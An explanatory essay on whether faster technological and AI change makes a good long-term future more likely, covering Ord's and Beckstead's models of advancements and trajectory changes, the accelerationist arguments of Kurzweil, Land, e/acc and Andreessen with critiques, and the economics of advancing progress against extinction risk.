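# Speed and direction in AI futures: does faster change raise or lower the odds of a good outcome?

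## What is the difference between the speed of change and its direction?

The speed of change is how soon, and how quickly, a given sequence of changes happens. The direction is which sequence happens, and so which kind of future people end up with. A vaccine reaching clinics in 2030 instead of 2035 is a difference of speed, while a surveillance system ending up answerable to one ruler instead of the courts is a difference of direction. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), both those who want faster development and those who want slower development often assume that the pace they favour also makes a good outcome more likely.

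Two terms recur in those arguments. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes very hard, though not necessarily impossible, to displace for a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill counts rulers who could change their minds but never do among the central cases. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which is based on uncertainty about the values powerful people will hold. They might come to hold any of many different values before the lock-in, but only a much smaller set remains likely afterwards.

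### The future as a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the future as a graph, with time along the bottom and the height of the line showing how much value humanity is realising at each moment. For a classical utilitarian, that height is all the happiness in the world minus all the suffering. Other theories could also include knowledge, art or the environment. The line is humanity's trajectory, and the area under it, from now until humanity's end, is the total value of the future.

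Drawing the graph requires assuming that value can be roughly added up and that each piece of it belongs to a date. The second assumption rules out judging the future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Ord also gives a benefit the same weight whenever it arrives. The graph leaves out rights and unbreakable rules, so far as they are separate from value.

Nobody knows the real shape of the line, so Ord studies four small, idealised changes whose value depends on only a few quantities. Here v0 is the value per year now, vT is the value per year at the end, m is the average value per year in between, and T is the number of years left. The whole future is worth m × T, and the four changes are worth approximately the following.

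| Change | Effect on the line | Worth if the end date stays put | Worth if the end date moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of d years | Slides left by d years | (vT − v0) × d | −v0 × d |
| Speed-up by a factor k | Squeezes together sideways | (vT − m) × (1 − 1/k) × T | −m × (1 − 1/k) × T |
| Gain of g per year | Rises by g everywhere | g × T | – |
| Enhancement by a factor h | Stretches upwards | (h − 1) × m × T | – |

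The first row is easy to derive. Suppose everything happens one year sooner. Humanity skips a year at today's level, which costs v0. If the end date stays put, because the end comes from something like a dying sun, humanity also picks up an extra year at the final level, worth vT. If the end comes from humanity's own technology, it probably moves forward a year along with everything else. The extra year never comes, and only the loss remains. (Ord notes one possible escape, that skipping a year might also skip that year's danger.)

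A speed-up is a lasting increase in the rate of change. Ord's example is a way of organising society that achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The lead from a speed-up keeps growing, whereas the lead from an advancement stays the same size.

Everyday talk of "speeding things up" confuses advancements with speed-ups, and usually only an advancement is possible. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, farming was an advancement, even though it seems to have quickened human progress a great deal. People invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so anyone who started early was only bringing forward something already on its way. Ord is less sure about the industrial revolution, and he mentions the phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once, as a possible true speed-up.

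Gains and enhancements raise the value of humanity's future over time without changing when things happen. Saving a species could be a gain, if its worth is proportional to how long it lasts. Making every future life one per cent better would be an enhancement. Ord also asks whether somebody would have made these changes later anyway, and he thinks this is true of many proposed enhancements. The enhancements most likely to be exceptions are improvements to humanity's values made before a lock-in.

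Reducing existential risk multiplies the expected value of the future, as an enhancement does. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies that value by 81/80, or 1.0125, however long and however good the future is. The value of an advancement doesn't scale with the length of the future in this way. Ord finds that if the future lasts a million years, most of it at a high plateau, moving everything forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He suspects that the one-year advancement would be far harder to achieve, perhaps requiring an effort comparable to the work of everyone alive for a year.

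### Sooner on the same course, or onto another

Ord's line records only how good things are, so two very different histories of equal value would look identical on it. Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), uses "trajectory" more loosely, for a set of graphs covering wealth, technology, happiness, science and culture. It distinguishes three kinds of benefit from doing good. Curing a child's blindness has proximate benefits, the fairly predictable ones that people normally have in mind. It may also speed up development, since the child grows into a more productive adult and economic growth or some invention comes slightly sooner. Some actions cause a trajectory change, which alters the course itself. Preventing human extinction would be the extreme example.

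We can tell faster development from a new course by asking whether the same thing would have happened anyway. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have, so his work mainly brought electric light a little earlier. Beckstead argued in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) that the United States Constitution is different, because the particular group of men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and it is now hard to change. Most of what Beckstead calls speeding up development is what Ord would call an advancement.

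Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, makes a similar division with a ship. Rowing helps the ship reach its current destination faster: more science, more technology, more growth. Steering means looking ahead and choosing a better destination. (The other items in his title stand for holding the ship in place, treating the people on board more fairly, and challenging whoever is in command.)

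Karnofsky makes a modest case for rowing. Life seems to have improved for the vast majority of people over the last couple of hundred years, and although he can't fully explain why, he expects the pattern to hold for at least a few more decades. It is much less clear whether life improved over the several hundred thousand years before that. Steering has a worse record. Its failures include historical communism, and he knows of few if any cases in which people foresaw a particular development more than ten or twenty years ahead and successfully intervened. He still supports steering because he thinks climate change and advanced AI are visible early enough to prepare for. He is cautious about a dramatic acceleration, which is reasonable because two centuries of improvement at ordinary speeds are weak evidence about what would happen at a much faster one.

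The ship comparison is imperfect because faster technological change may well alter where the world ends up, while rowing a boat harder need not change where it is heading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development, not its pace, but that conclusion leaves open whether pace affects safety. *Speeding up development*, a short EA Forum reference entry, points out that the phrase "speeding up progress" can prejudge the question, because it implies that the developments are good. It adds that the largest effect of faster development might be the trajectory changes it makes more or less likely.

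### Keeping timing apart from odds

A little bookkeeping keeps the two questions separate. Suppose there are only two possible futures, a good one, G, with probability p, and a bad one, B, with probability 1 − p. The expected value of the future is

V = p·V(G) + (1 − p)·V(B)

Now let the pace of change, s, rise slightly. By the product rule of calculus, V changes at the rate

p·dV(G)/ds + (1 − p)·dV(B)/ds + [V(G) − V(B)]·dp/ds

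The first two terms cover changes within each future, where the same events come sooner or life turns out somewhat better or worse. The last term covers the odds, multiplying the gap between the two futures by dp/ds, the amount by which a faster pace raises or lowers the chance of the good one. Separating the terms shows which claim an argument depends on, but it doesn't establish whether that claim is true. People merge the two questions when they assume the sign of dp/ds without arguing for it. "Faster progress means a better future" assumes that the sign is positive, or at least that the last term is too small to matter, while "Slower is safer" assumes that it is negative.

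Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year at today's level is worth 1. The good future lasts a million years at about 10 a year, so V(G) is 10 million. In the bad future, humanity carries on as now for a century and then dies out, so V(B) is 100. The probability of the good future, p, is 0.8. Now suppose everything happens one year sooner. If the end date of the good future stays fixed, Ord's formula gives a benefit of 10 − 1 = 9 in that future. In the bad future, extinction also comes a year sooner, which loses 1. The two timing terms add up to 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.

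The gap between the futures is almost 10 million. If the extra speed lowers p by one in a million, from 0.8 to 0.799999, the loss is about 10, which outweighs the 7 gained from the year's head start. If it raises p by the same amount, the total benefit is about 17. A shift of one percentage point in either direction changes the result by about 100,000, which makes the 7 negligible by comparison.

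This result depends mostly on how long the good future lasts. If it lasts only a thousand years, the timing terms still come to 7, but the gap shrinks to 9,900, and p would have to fall by about seven in ten thousand to cancel the benefit. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations can therefore put much more weight on timing without making an arithmetic error.

In his thesis, Beckstead worked through an example of how faster progress could reduce existential risk. He assumed a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers over the next hundred years, a 1 per cent chance that such a war would become a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that a major nuclear war would end in extinction. He also assumed that getting through this period one year faster, in 99 years instead of 100, would cut the risk of war by a hundredth. Together, these figures imply a reduction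 in existential risk of one in a hundred million. He put humanity's expected future at 10 billion years, so that reduction would be worth 100 extra years of civilisation.

Beckstead called the calculation speculative, and it depends heavily on the figure of 10 billion years. With an expected future of a million years, the same reduction adds about four days. He was also open to someone else calculating that faster development shortens the expected future by 100 years, since new dangers might arrive sooner too. But he thought it unlikely that the effects on risk would all cancel out. That seems right, so both the size and the sign of dp/ds need evidence.

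A model with only two possible futures is obviously too simple. Beckstead circulated an argument for looking beyond existential risk to trajectory changes in general, and published Bostrom's reply. Bostrom wrote that permanent lock-in to a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe, and that the concept is most useful if likely outcomes fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad. If they are spread evenly across the range in between, he wrote, we need a more complicated calculation.

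MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks surviving futures vary enormously in value. He multiplies the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future by the value of the future if humanity avoids one, which is the formula above with V(B) set to zero. For illustration, he assumes an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing the remaining risk would then add 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future (20 points times 10 per cent). Making surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent times the missing 90), or 36 times as much. These are rough guesses, though he says they are close to his own views. If they are roughly right, a change of pace could do most of its good or harm by changing V(G), even if it barely changes the chance of survival. A stable world dictatorship could count as either a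 bad future or a poor version of a good one. The total is the same under either classification, but the effect appears in a different term.

Three groups of writers give different answers on whether faster change makes a good outcome more likely. Accelerationists want technological or economic change to go faster, and they generally expect speed itself to help produce a good future. Advocates of differential technology development want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, because they think the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace. Writers on value lock-in care most about which values and rulers are in place when society's course becomes fixed. MacAskill thinks AI could bring that moment on quite suddenly, by producing decisive technologies within years or decades.

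## How did faster change come to be equated with better change?

Writers who treat faster change as better change have mostly reached that view in one of four ways: they extrapolate from past gains, trust competition to select good outcomes, count the losses from delay but not the losses it might prevent, or define progress to mean improvement. The best-known accelerationist texts combine these arguments and disagree, sometimes completely, about who benefits in the end.

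### Extrapolating from past gains

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology develops by positive feedback. Each generation of tools helps people build the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it. He thought any single method eventually reaches its limit, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, but that another then takes over. His main evidence was a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. It showed computing speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

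He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. A decade at twice today's rate delivers 20 years' worth of progress, the next decade at four times today's rate delivers 40, and five years at eight times today's rate deliver another 40, so a century of progress takes only 25 years. Over a century, the total passes 20,000 years. (This counts each decade at its final rate. A smooth doubling gives about 15,000 years, which makes little difference to the argument.) Kurzweil called the nearly vertical part of the curve the Singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and he puts the Singularity at 2045.

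On the direction of change, Kurzweil wrote that civilisation would remain human, even though most of its intelligence would be non-biological. He expected superhuman machines to look after the wishes of biological people using a trivial portion of their capacity. He also wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", but he still expected a good outcome because he thought constructive uses of technology would outweigh destructive ones, "as I believe they do today".

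The argument has three premises: technology is accelerating, its benefits have outweighed its harms so far, and they will continue to do so as the pace rises. Kurzweil's chart supports the first. For the second, he asked how many people in 2000 would want to return to the poor, disease-filled lives that 99 per cent of humanity led a couple of centuries earlier. That is a good question, and it makes the argument persuasive. The gains are large and come from many technologies, and people who lived before them might well have thought the accompanying risks mad to take.

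The third premise has much less support. The historical record was written by survivors, so it includes many harms that people recovered from but cannot include human extinction. Kurzweil himself described dangers with no precedent in that record, including engineered pathogens worse than nuclear weapons and self-replicating microscopic robots that nobody can stop. His forecasts have also been uneven. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that computers would "disappear" by 2009, with eyeglasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto our retinas. His 2029 date for human-level AI looks much less outlandish in 2026 than it once did, but getting the date right would be evidence about the speed of change, not about whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

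### Trusting the process

The philosopher Nick Land reached accelerationism from a different starting point. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he contrasts capitalism with a thermostat, which uses negative feedback to correct any drift from its set temperature. Capitalism, he argues, runs on positive feedback, with commerce and industry stimulating each other in a runaway process. He draws on the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who suggested in 1972 that revolutionaries should push further into the market instead of withdrawing from it. The word "accelerationism" came later from the critic Benjamin Noys, who meant it as a criticism, according to e-flux's *Escape Velocities*.

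Land does not promise that the outcome will be good for people. Capitalism "grows in order to grow", he writes, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He calls the process inherently nihilistic because it has no purpose beyond itself. On this view, direction is not a separate question, because the process can only intensify and Land recognises no outside standard for judging where it ends up.

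He also argues that acceleration uses up the time people need for making decisions, until institutions can only act too late. This is one way speed could affect the direction society takes, because people with less time to deliberate have fewer chances to choose. Anyone who hopes to steer would see that as a loss. Land bases all this on an analogy with feedback machinery and a reading of Marx, Nietzsche and modern history. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on his idea of capital as an alien artificial intelligence, credits him with following real tendencies in capitalism, but also identifies internal contradictions that give good reason to doubt whether capital could break away from human beings as he believes.

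Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, used physics to support Land's picture and gave it a more cheerful tone. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who later founded the technology company Extropic. His collaborators included another pseudonymous user, bayeslord. The name "effective accelerationism" is a mocking reference to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members worry about AI.

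The argument in Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* goes roughly as follows.

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly capable arrangements of this kind.
3. Competitive markets find useful innovations better than planners do, because nobody can observe or model a whole civilisation well enough to control it.
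4. People should therefore help the process along, following what Beff calls the "will of the universe".

On his account, the process leads to larger and smarter civilisations, not necessarily human, spreading beyond the solar system. Beff writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expects intelligence to move into other materials. He answers the worry that the successors might be unconscious "zombies" by saying that conscious intelligence would outcompete them. He supports this very large claim only by asserting that consciousness gives an evolutionary advantage.

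The first step relies on work by the physicist Jeremy England and on a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem compares the probability of a microscopic process with the probability of exactly the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy produced and k is a physical constant. The formula helps explain why eggs break but don't reassemble. It doesn't rank possible futures against each other, so concluding from it that the universe favours clever civilisations takes several further assumptions. Even if an outcome is shown to be likely, that gives nobody a reason to want it. One reader replied to the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the ecosystem.

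The case for markets is better, and Beff supports it with a theorem from evolutionary biology, Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. A simple version needs only a little algebra. Suppose firms of type i make up a share xᵢ of the economy and grow at a fixed rate rᵢ, and let r̄ be the average growth rate. Firms that grow faster than average gain share, at a rate of xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The average growth rate therefore changes by

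dr̄/dt = Σ xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)² = the variance of r

Suppose half the economy consists of firms growing at 10 per cent a year and the other half of firms growing at 2 per cent. The average growth rate is 6 per cent and the variance is 0.04², or 0.0016, so the average initially rises by 0.16 percentage points a year. Without variety in growth rates, it wouldn't rise. Beff concludes that regulators who suppress variety also suppress adaptation.

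But the calculation gives the same result whether the faster firms grow by curing diseases or by dumping waste in rivers, because selection favours whatever grows. Growth and human benefit coincide only when laws, customers and competitors align them, and e/acc distrusts some of the institutions that do this.

One serious argument that remains is that when nobody knows the right answer, it helps to have many people trying different things. A mistaken or corrupt central authority can impose one mistake on everybody. But trial and error requires that people survive the errors and that the trials continue, and a single firm or government that won outright could end them.

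### Speed and navigation

Some accelerationists objected to pure speed nearly a decade before e/acc. In *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek wrote that Land "confuses speed with acceleration". They argued that capitalism may move fast, but only within fixed limits, because inventions still have to make a profit. They wanted an acceleration that was "also navigational", meaning that a society would explore many possible futures and choose among them. They were asking for a different direction and expected more technological progress to come with it.

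Williams and Srnicek pointed to working hours and to what companies make. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day. Productivity grew, but work spread into the rest of life. Companies fought over patents and sold slightly better gadgets while more ambitious projects, such as space travel, stalled. "Never believe that technology will be sufficient to save us," they wrote. They thought technology was necessary, but that its effects also depended on who held political and economic power.

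Land replied that the left-wing accelerationists' distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration was "wholly artificial". Anything that consistently feeds acceleration, he wrote, "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This makes his claim true by definition, so it can't settle whether a differently run economy would have developed different technologies. Land made a better point when he said that left-wing accelerationism seemed to have turned back into ordinary socialist politics.

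Williams and Srnicek acknowledged that their own examples of navigation had failed. These were Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt to run an economy with computer models and democratic participation, and Soviet experiments in planning by computer. Williams and Srnicek admired both, and blamed the failures on the political and technological constraints of the time. They were right that speed doesn't supply a direction, but they didn't show that anyone could steer a fast-moving economy.

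### Counting only the costs of delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought these strands to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and the law of accelerating returns from Kurzweil, and named both men among his "patron saints", alongside the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord. The borrowings don't fit together very well. For Land, the machine uses people as a temporary host, while Andreessen writes that it "works for us". Kurzweil presented acceleration as a law, but Andreessen calls for deliberate effort to make sure it is fulfilled.

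His most quoted claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so if it arrives later, people it would have saved will die. He calls such deaths "a form of murder".

The argument draws attention to the victims of delay, who are easy to overlook. People killed by a harmful product can often be identified, but nobody can name those who would have lived if a treatment had arrived two years earlier. Andreessen's historical example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Richard Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, but the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. He says its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, although historians usually trace it to West German environmental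 policy in the 1970s. Whatever the principle's origin, refusing a technology can also do great harm.

But delay could also prevent deaths. A critical column in Fortune (2023) brought up the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end". Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that a year's delay would lead to a million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the same delay would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the chance of everybody dying by one in 8,000. That comparison ignores future generations. Delay might not reduce the risk, or might even raise it, but anyone who calls delay murder has to estimate its effect on that risk.

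In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Gary Marcus complained that Andreessen discusses nuclear power without mentioning nuclear war. Marcus, an AI scientist who has founded two AI companies and calls himself a techno-optimist, added that the manifesto cites no empirical study. Andreessen does use one estimate, by the economist William Nordhaus, that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the economic value they create. This supports his claim that the benefits of innovation spread widely, but it doesn't measure the damage a dangerous technology could do.

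### Defining progress as improvement

Andreessen writes that "We believe growth is progress" and that "everything good is downstream of growth". Kurzweil similarly describes evolution as the purpose of life and as a movement towards greater knowledge, beauty and love, though he insists that his forecasts rest on economic incentives and not on this spiritual reading. Such definitions prejudge the question, as the EA Forum entry warned about the phrase "speeding up progress". They also don't help people decide whether to speed up a particular technology, because people would still have to find out whether it was progress.

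People had some reason to equate faster change with better change. Economic growth lets people buy more of what they choose, and richer societies can pay for clean water, schools and vaccines. For much of modern history, anyone who used growth as a proxy for improvement would usually have been right.

Growth stops working as a stand-in for improvement where the stakes are highest. A year of 5 per cent growth looks the same in the national accounts whether or not the activity behind it carried a one per cent chance of catastrophe. Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* endorsed the manifesto as a blast against the gloom of the 2010s, but restated techno-optimism in different terms, starting by separating several types of optimism. A person can be confident that AI will keep getting more capable but quite unsure whether that will make people better off.

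### Is slower safer?

People who fear a technology can skip the same step in the opposite direction. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay warning that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves out of control. He recommended relinquishment, or not developing technologies that are too dangerous. The appeal is that a self-replicating weapon can't kill anyone if nobody builds it.

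Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real but rejected Joy's conclusion. He argued that banning a broad field would drive the work underground, where "less responsible practitioners" would hold all the expertise. A ban would also stop useful research, including cancer treatments that depend on the same biology. He preferred narrow bans, such as one on building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, combined with regulation and investment in defences. He took some comfort from the fact that people had contained computer viruses fairly well without giving up computers.

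The reply is a sound objection to the idea that slowing down is generally safer, because a slowdown also changes who does the work, and cautious developers are the most likely to comply. But Kurzweil's evidence that defences would work is thin. Engineers can repair software after the first attack, whereas the first release of an engineered pathogen might kill millions. He answered that people would take lethal threats far more seriously, which is plausible, but they might still not act in time.

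By the end of the exchange, very little of the disagreement was about pace. Kurzweil wrote that both men thought technology should progress and that they differed, if at all, over how selective to be about what to give up. Anyone who calls for a halt to AI development today needs to answer the same questions about who would stop, who would carry on, and what people would do with the extra time.

### From manifestos to policy

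By October 2023 "decel", short for decelerationist, was an insult, and a writer at 404 Media who criticised Andreessen's manifesto expected to be called one. The following month, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Many people online explained the dispute as accelerationists against decels. These labels show how onlookers sorted themselves but are very weak evidence of why the board acted. The board had said that Altman was not consistently candid with it. A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about safety or the pace of development.

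Some people fitted neither label. Late that November, the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin answered Andreessen with an essay on steering technology towards defence. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, noted that the essay had been praised both by people who wanted to speed AI up and by people who wanted to slow it down. Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's position was not solely "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

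The accelerationists' influence on one another is easy to document. diyhpl.us' transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) records the e/acc founders talking with Andreessen, whose Twitter name is pmarca, seven months before his manifesto. They already spoke of the "techno-capital machine", and his list of patron saints confirms the influence. There is also good evidence that he had access to politicians. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was about to attend Schumer's forum on AI. Monica Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. This access gave him the chance to influence policy, but it doesn't show that he changed any particular decision.

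American policy has used the language of speed. An executive order of January 2025 committed the United States to "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI, and the White House titled its July AI plan *Winning the Race*. In *The Stories We Govern By*, a paper in the 2025 proceedings of the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, Oldenburg and Papyshev see a shift towards accelerationist and nationalist rhetoric in the January order.

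The need to win a race is a separate argument for speed. It assumes the world will turn out better if one country gets there before another, so it is partly a claim about direction. Andreessen also makes this argument, writing that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals, but officials could have arrived at it without him.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main study compares three manifestos. One is Andreessen's. Another comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, and the third from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. The researchers asked the same four questions of each text:

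- What future do its authors want or fear?
- Whom do they expect to win and lose?
- What part do they give to science and technology?
- How much room do they leave for human choice?

They found that each of the three groups treats the future as largely settled unless people adopt its remedy. They also found that Andreessen, despite praising individual choice, assumes a straightforward positive relationship between technological progress, free markets and human flourishing.

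The study covers only one text per camp, so it can't show how many people hold these views. It also can't trace their influence, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else. They cite an earlier study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which found that national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments wrote those strategies before e/acc existed, so similar wording in a later policy is weak evidence of where the policy came from.

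Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, argues that conclusions rooted in the tech industry's quasi-religious beliefs now pass for settled fact. Her examples include the beliefs that AI is the most transformative technology of all time and that society can only adapt to it. Some people may well have absorbed such ideas from Silicon Valley, but others could have concluded that AI is transformative by watching what it can do, so we can't infer the belief's source from its popularity.

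The accelerationists have kept making their case. On January 1, 2026, Andreessen's firm, a16z, reissued the 2023 conversation *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* in a series called "Perennial". Verdon still argues for e/acc under his own name. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview recorded for a documentary, has chapters titled "Accelerate or Die" and "Pause Debate". He also debated Buterin on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, which the firm reposted in April 2026. The hosts summarised e/acc as pushing progress as quickly as possible, and asked both men whether AI should slow down and whether anyone can steer its acceleration.

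## If the path is fixed, is it better to travel it sooner?

Suppose the same inventions, reforms and mistakes will come in the same order whatever anyone does, but people can still affect when they come. Economists have a well-developed argument that sooner is better, and it is a good argument for the next few generations.

### The economic case

A simple version appears in Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), a post on an economics blog. Imagine a country that spends nothing on innovation and doesn't grow. For a single year it invests, and its farmers learn to rotate their crops. Output per worker rises by a fraction g and stays higher, because nobody forgets how crop rotation works. If r is the rate at which we discount later income, the permanent gain is worth g/r of a year's output. The cost is x/y, the share of output that went into innovation.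 With growth of 1.8 per cent, a discount rate of 5 per cent and innovation spending of 2.7 per cent of output,

benefit ÷ cost = (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 ≈ 13.3

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), the paper the post explains, Jones and Summers also considered slow adoption, the need for new equipment and other complications, and still found benefits many times the cost.

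The economist Matt Clancy considers a smaller change, in which American income per person grows by 2.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent for one year, then returns to 2 per cent growth. Income would remain about 0.1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is about $30 billion a year at first.

### When the end comes sooner too

These calculations assume the gain lasts forever. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asked what happens to the argument if humanity's future has an end. He considered the pure advancement from his classification, in which science, the economy, institutions and moral norms all move ahead by a year.

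Whether that helps depends, as his formulas showed, on whether the end date stays fixed or comes sooner too. Economists would call a fixed end date exogenous and one that moves with progress endogenous. A civilisation could bring about an endogenous end by inventing a fatal weapon, using up its resources or collapsing under accumulated bureaucracy.

Suppose quality of life is 1 today and rises by 0.01 a year, and humanity lasts 100 years. After t years, quality of life is 1 + 0.01t. Total quality of life over the century is the area under that line, 100 + 50 = 150. Now suppose everything happens a year sooner.

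| | Years remaining | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 150 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 100 | 151 |
| One year ahead, end also a year sooner | 99 | 148.995 |

In both advanced cases, humanity skips the first year, which was worth 1.005. If the end date stays put, people get an extra year at the end, when the line is highest. That year is worth 2.005, for a net gain of 1. If the end date also moves a year earlier, nothing replaces the skipped year and 1.005 is lost. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

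This result doesn't hold on every way of valuing the future. In the last row, the average quality of the years people live through rises slightly, from 1.5 to 1.505, so someone who cared only about that average would still favour the advancement. Ord says his argument holds on any view that counts a future as worse if it has less wellbeing both in total and on average, taking the average over the whole period up to the original end date. Advancement is also beneficial if the world today contains more bad than good, because it skips a bad year. Few advocates of progress believe that, but it isn't absurd for anyone who gives much weight to the suffering of animals on factory farms.

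Ord calls himself a natural optimist and an advocate for progress, and he doesn't conclude that advancing progress is bad. He takes no position on which kind of end is more likely. He objects that the usual case for progress depends on which is more likely, yet hardly ever mentions the question.

### Infinite futures and impatience

Growth models often avoid this problem by assuming the future never ends. The advanced path is then 0.01 higher than the original at every moment, a gain that adds up to 10 over a thousand years and 10,000 over a million. The skipped year never counts as a loss because there is always another year to bring forward. Ord finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme in which each round of investors is paid with the next round's money and the debt never falls due.

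A discount rate on value has a similar effect even when the future is finite. In the case where the end comes a year sooner, people are better off by 0.01 a year for 99 years, a total of 0.99 before discounting, and then lose a final year worth 1.995. If wellbeing counts for 5 per cent less with each year that passes, the gains shrink to about 0.199 and the distant loss to about 0.014. The advancement then counts as a gain of 0.185, even though it destroys 1.005 units of value. The sign changes at a discount rate of only about 1.3 per cent.

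Discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later is different from discounting money. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in 2076 because its owner can invest it, and because people in 2076 will probably be richer and need it less. Neither reason applies to wellbeing itself. Ord points out that eminent economists, including Arthur Pigou and Frank Ramsey, rejected discounting wellbeing in this way. He also cites experiments in which people choosing for others, such as future generations, were roughly indifferent to when a benefit arrived.

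A better reason to discount future benefits is that humanity might not survive to enjoy them. But economists usually model this risk as a constant yearly chance of extinction, unaffected by what people do. That assumes an answer to Ord's question, because it makes the danger depend on how much time passes and not on how far technology has advanced.

Someone could accept all this and still prefer an earlier benefit. That position is consistent, but it leaves the people living at the end worse off and works only if they count for very little. Ord describes it as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Most advocates of progress want to make a much stronger claim, usually that faster progress is good for humanity as a whole.

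### Protection from nature

Faster progress might make up for the lost year by lengthening the future. If a society becomes able to deflect asteroids and feed itself through a volcanic winter a year sooner, it spends one year less exposed to such disasters. The benefit can't exceed the natural extinction risk in a single year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how large that risk could be.

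"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" estimates a limit on the natural extinction rate from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. By the same reasoning, the two-million-year history of the genus *Homo* suggests that the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000.

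Only species that survive can do this calculation, which could make extinction look rarer than it is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that it was usually small. If extinction were very common, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so early, so humanity's long past is evidence against a very high extinction rate. The bias becomes severe only if developing science early is almost impossible, for example because it always takes nearly 200,000 years, which they thought implausible. The figures also fit the fossil record of other mammals.

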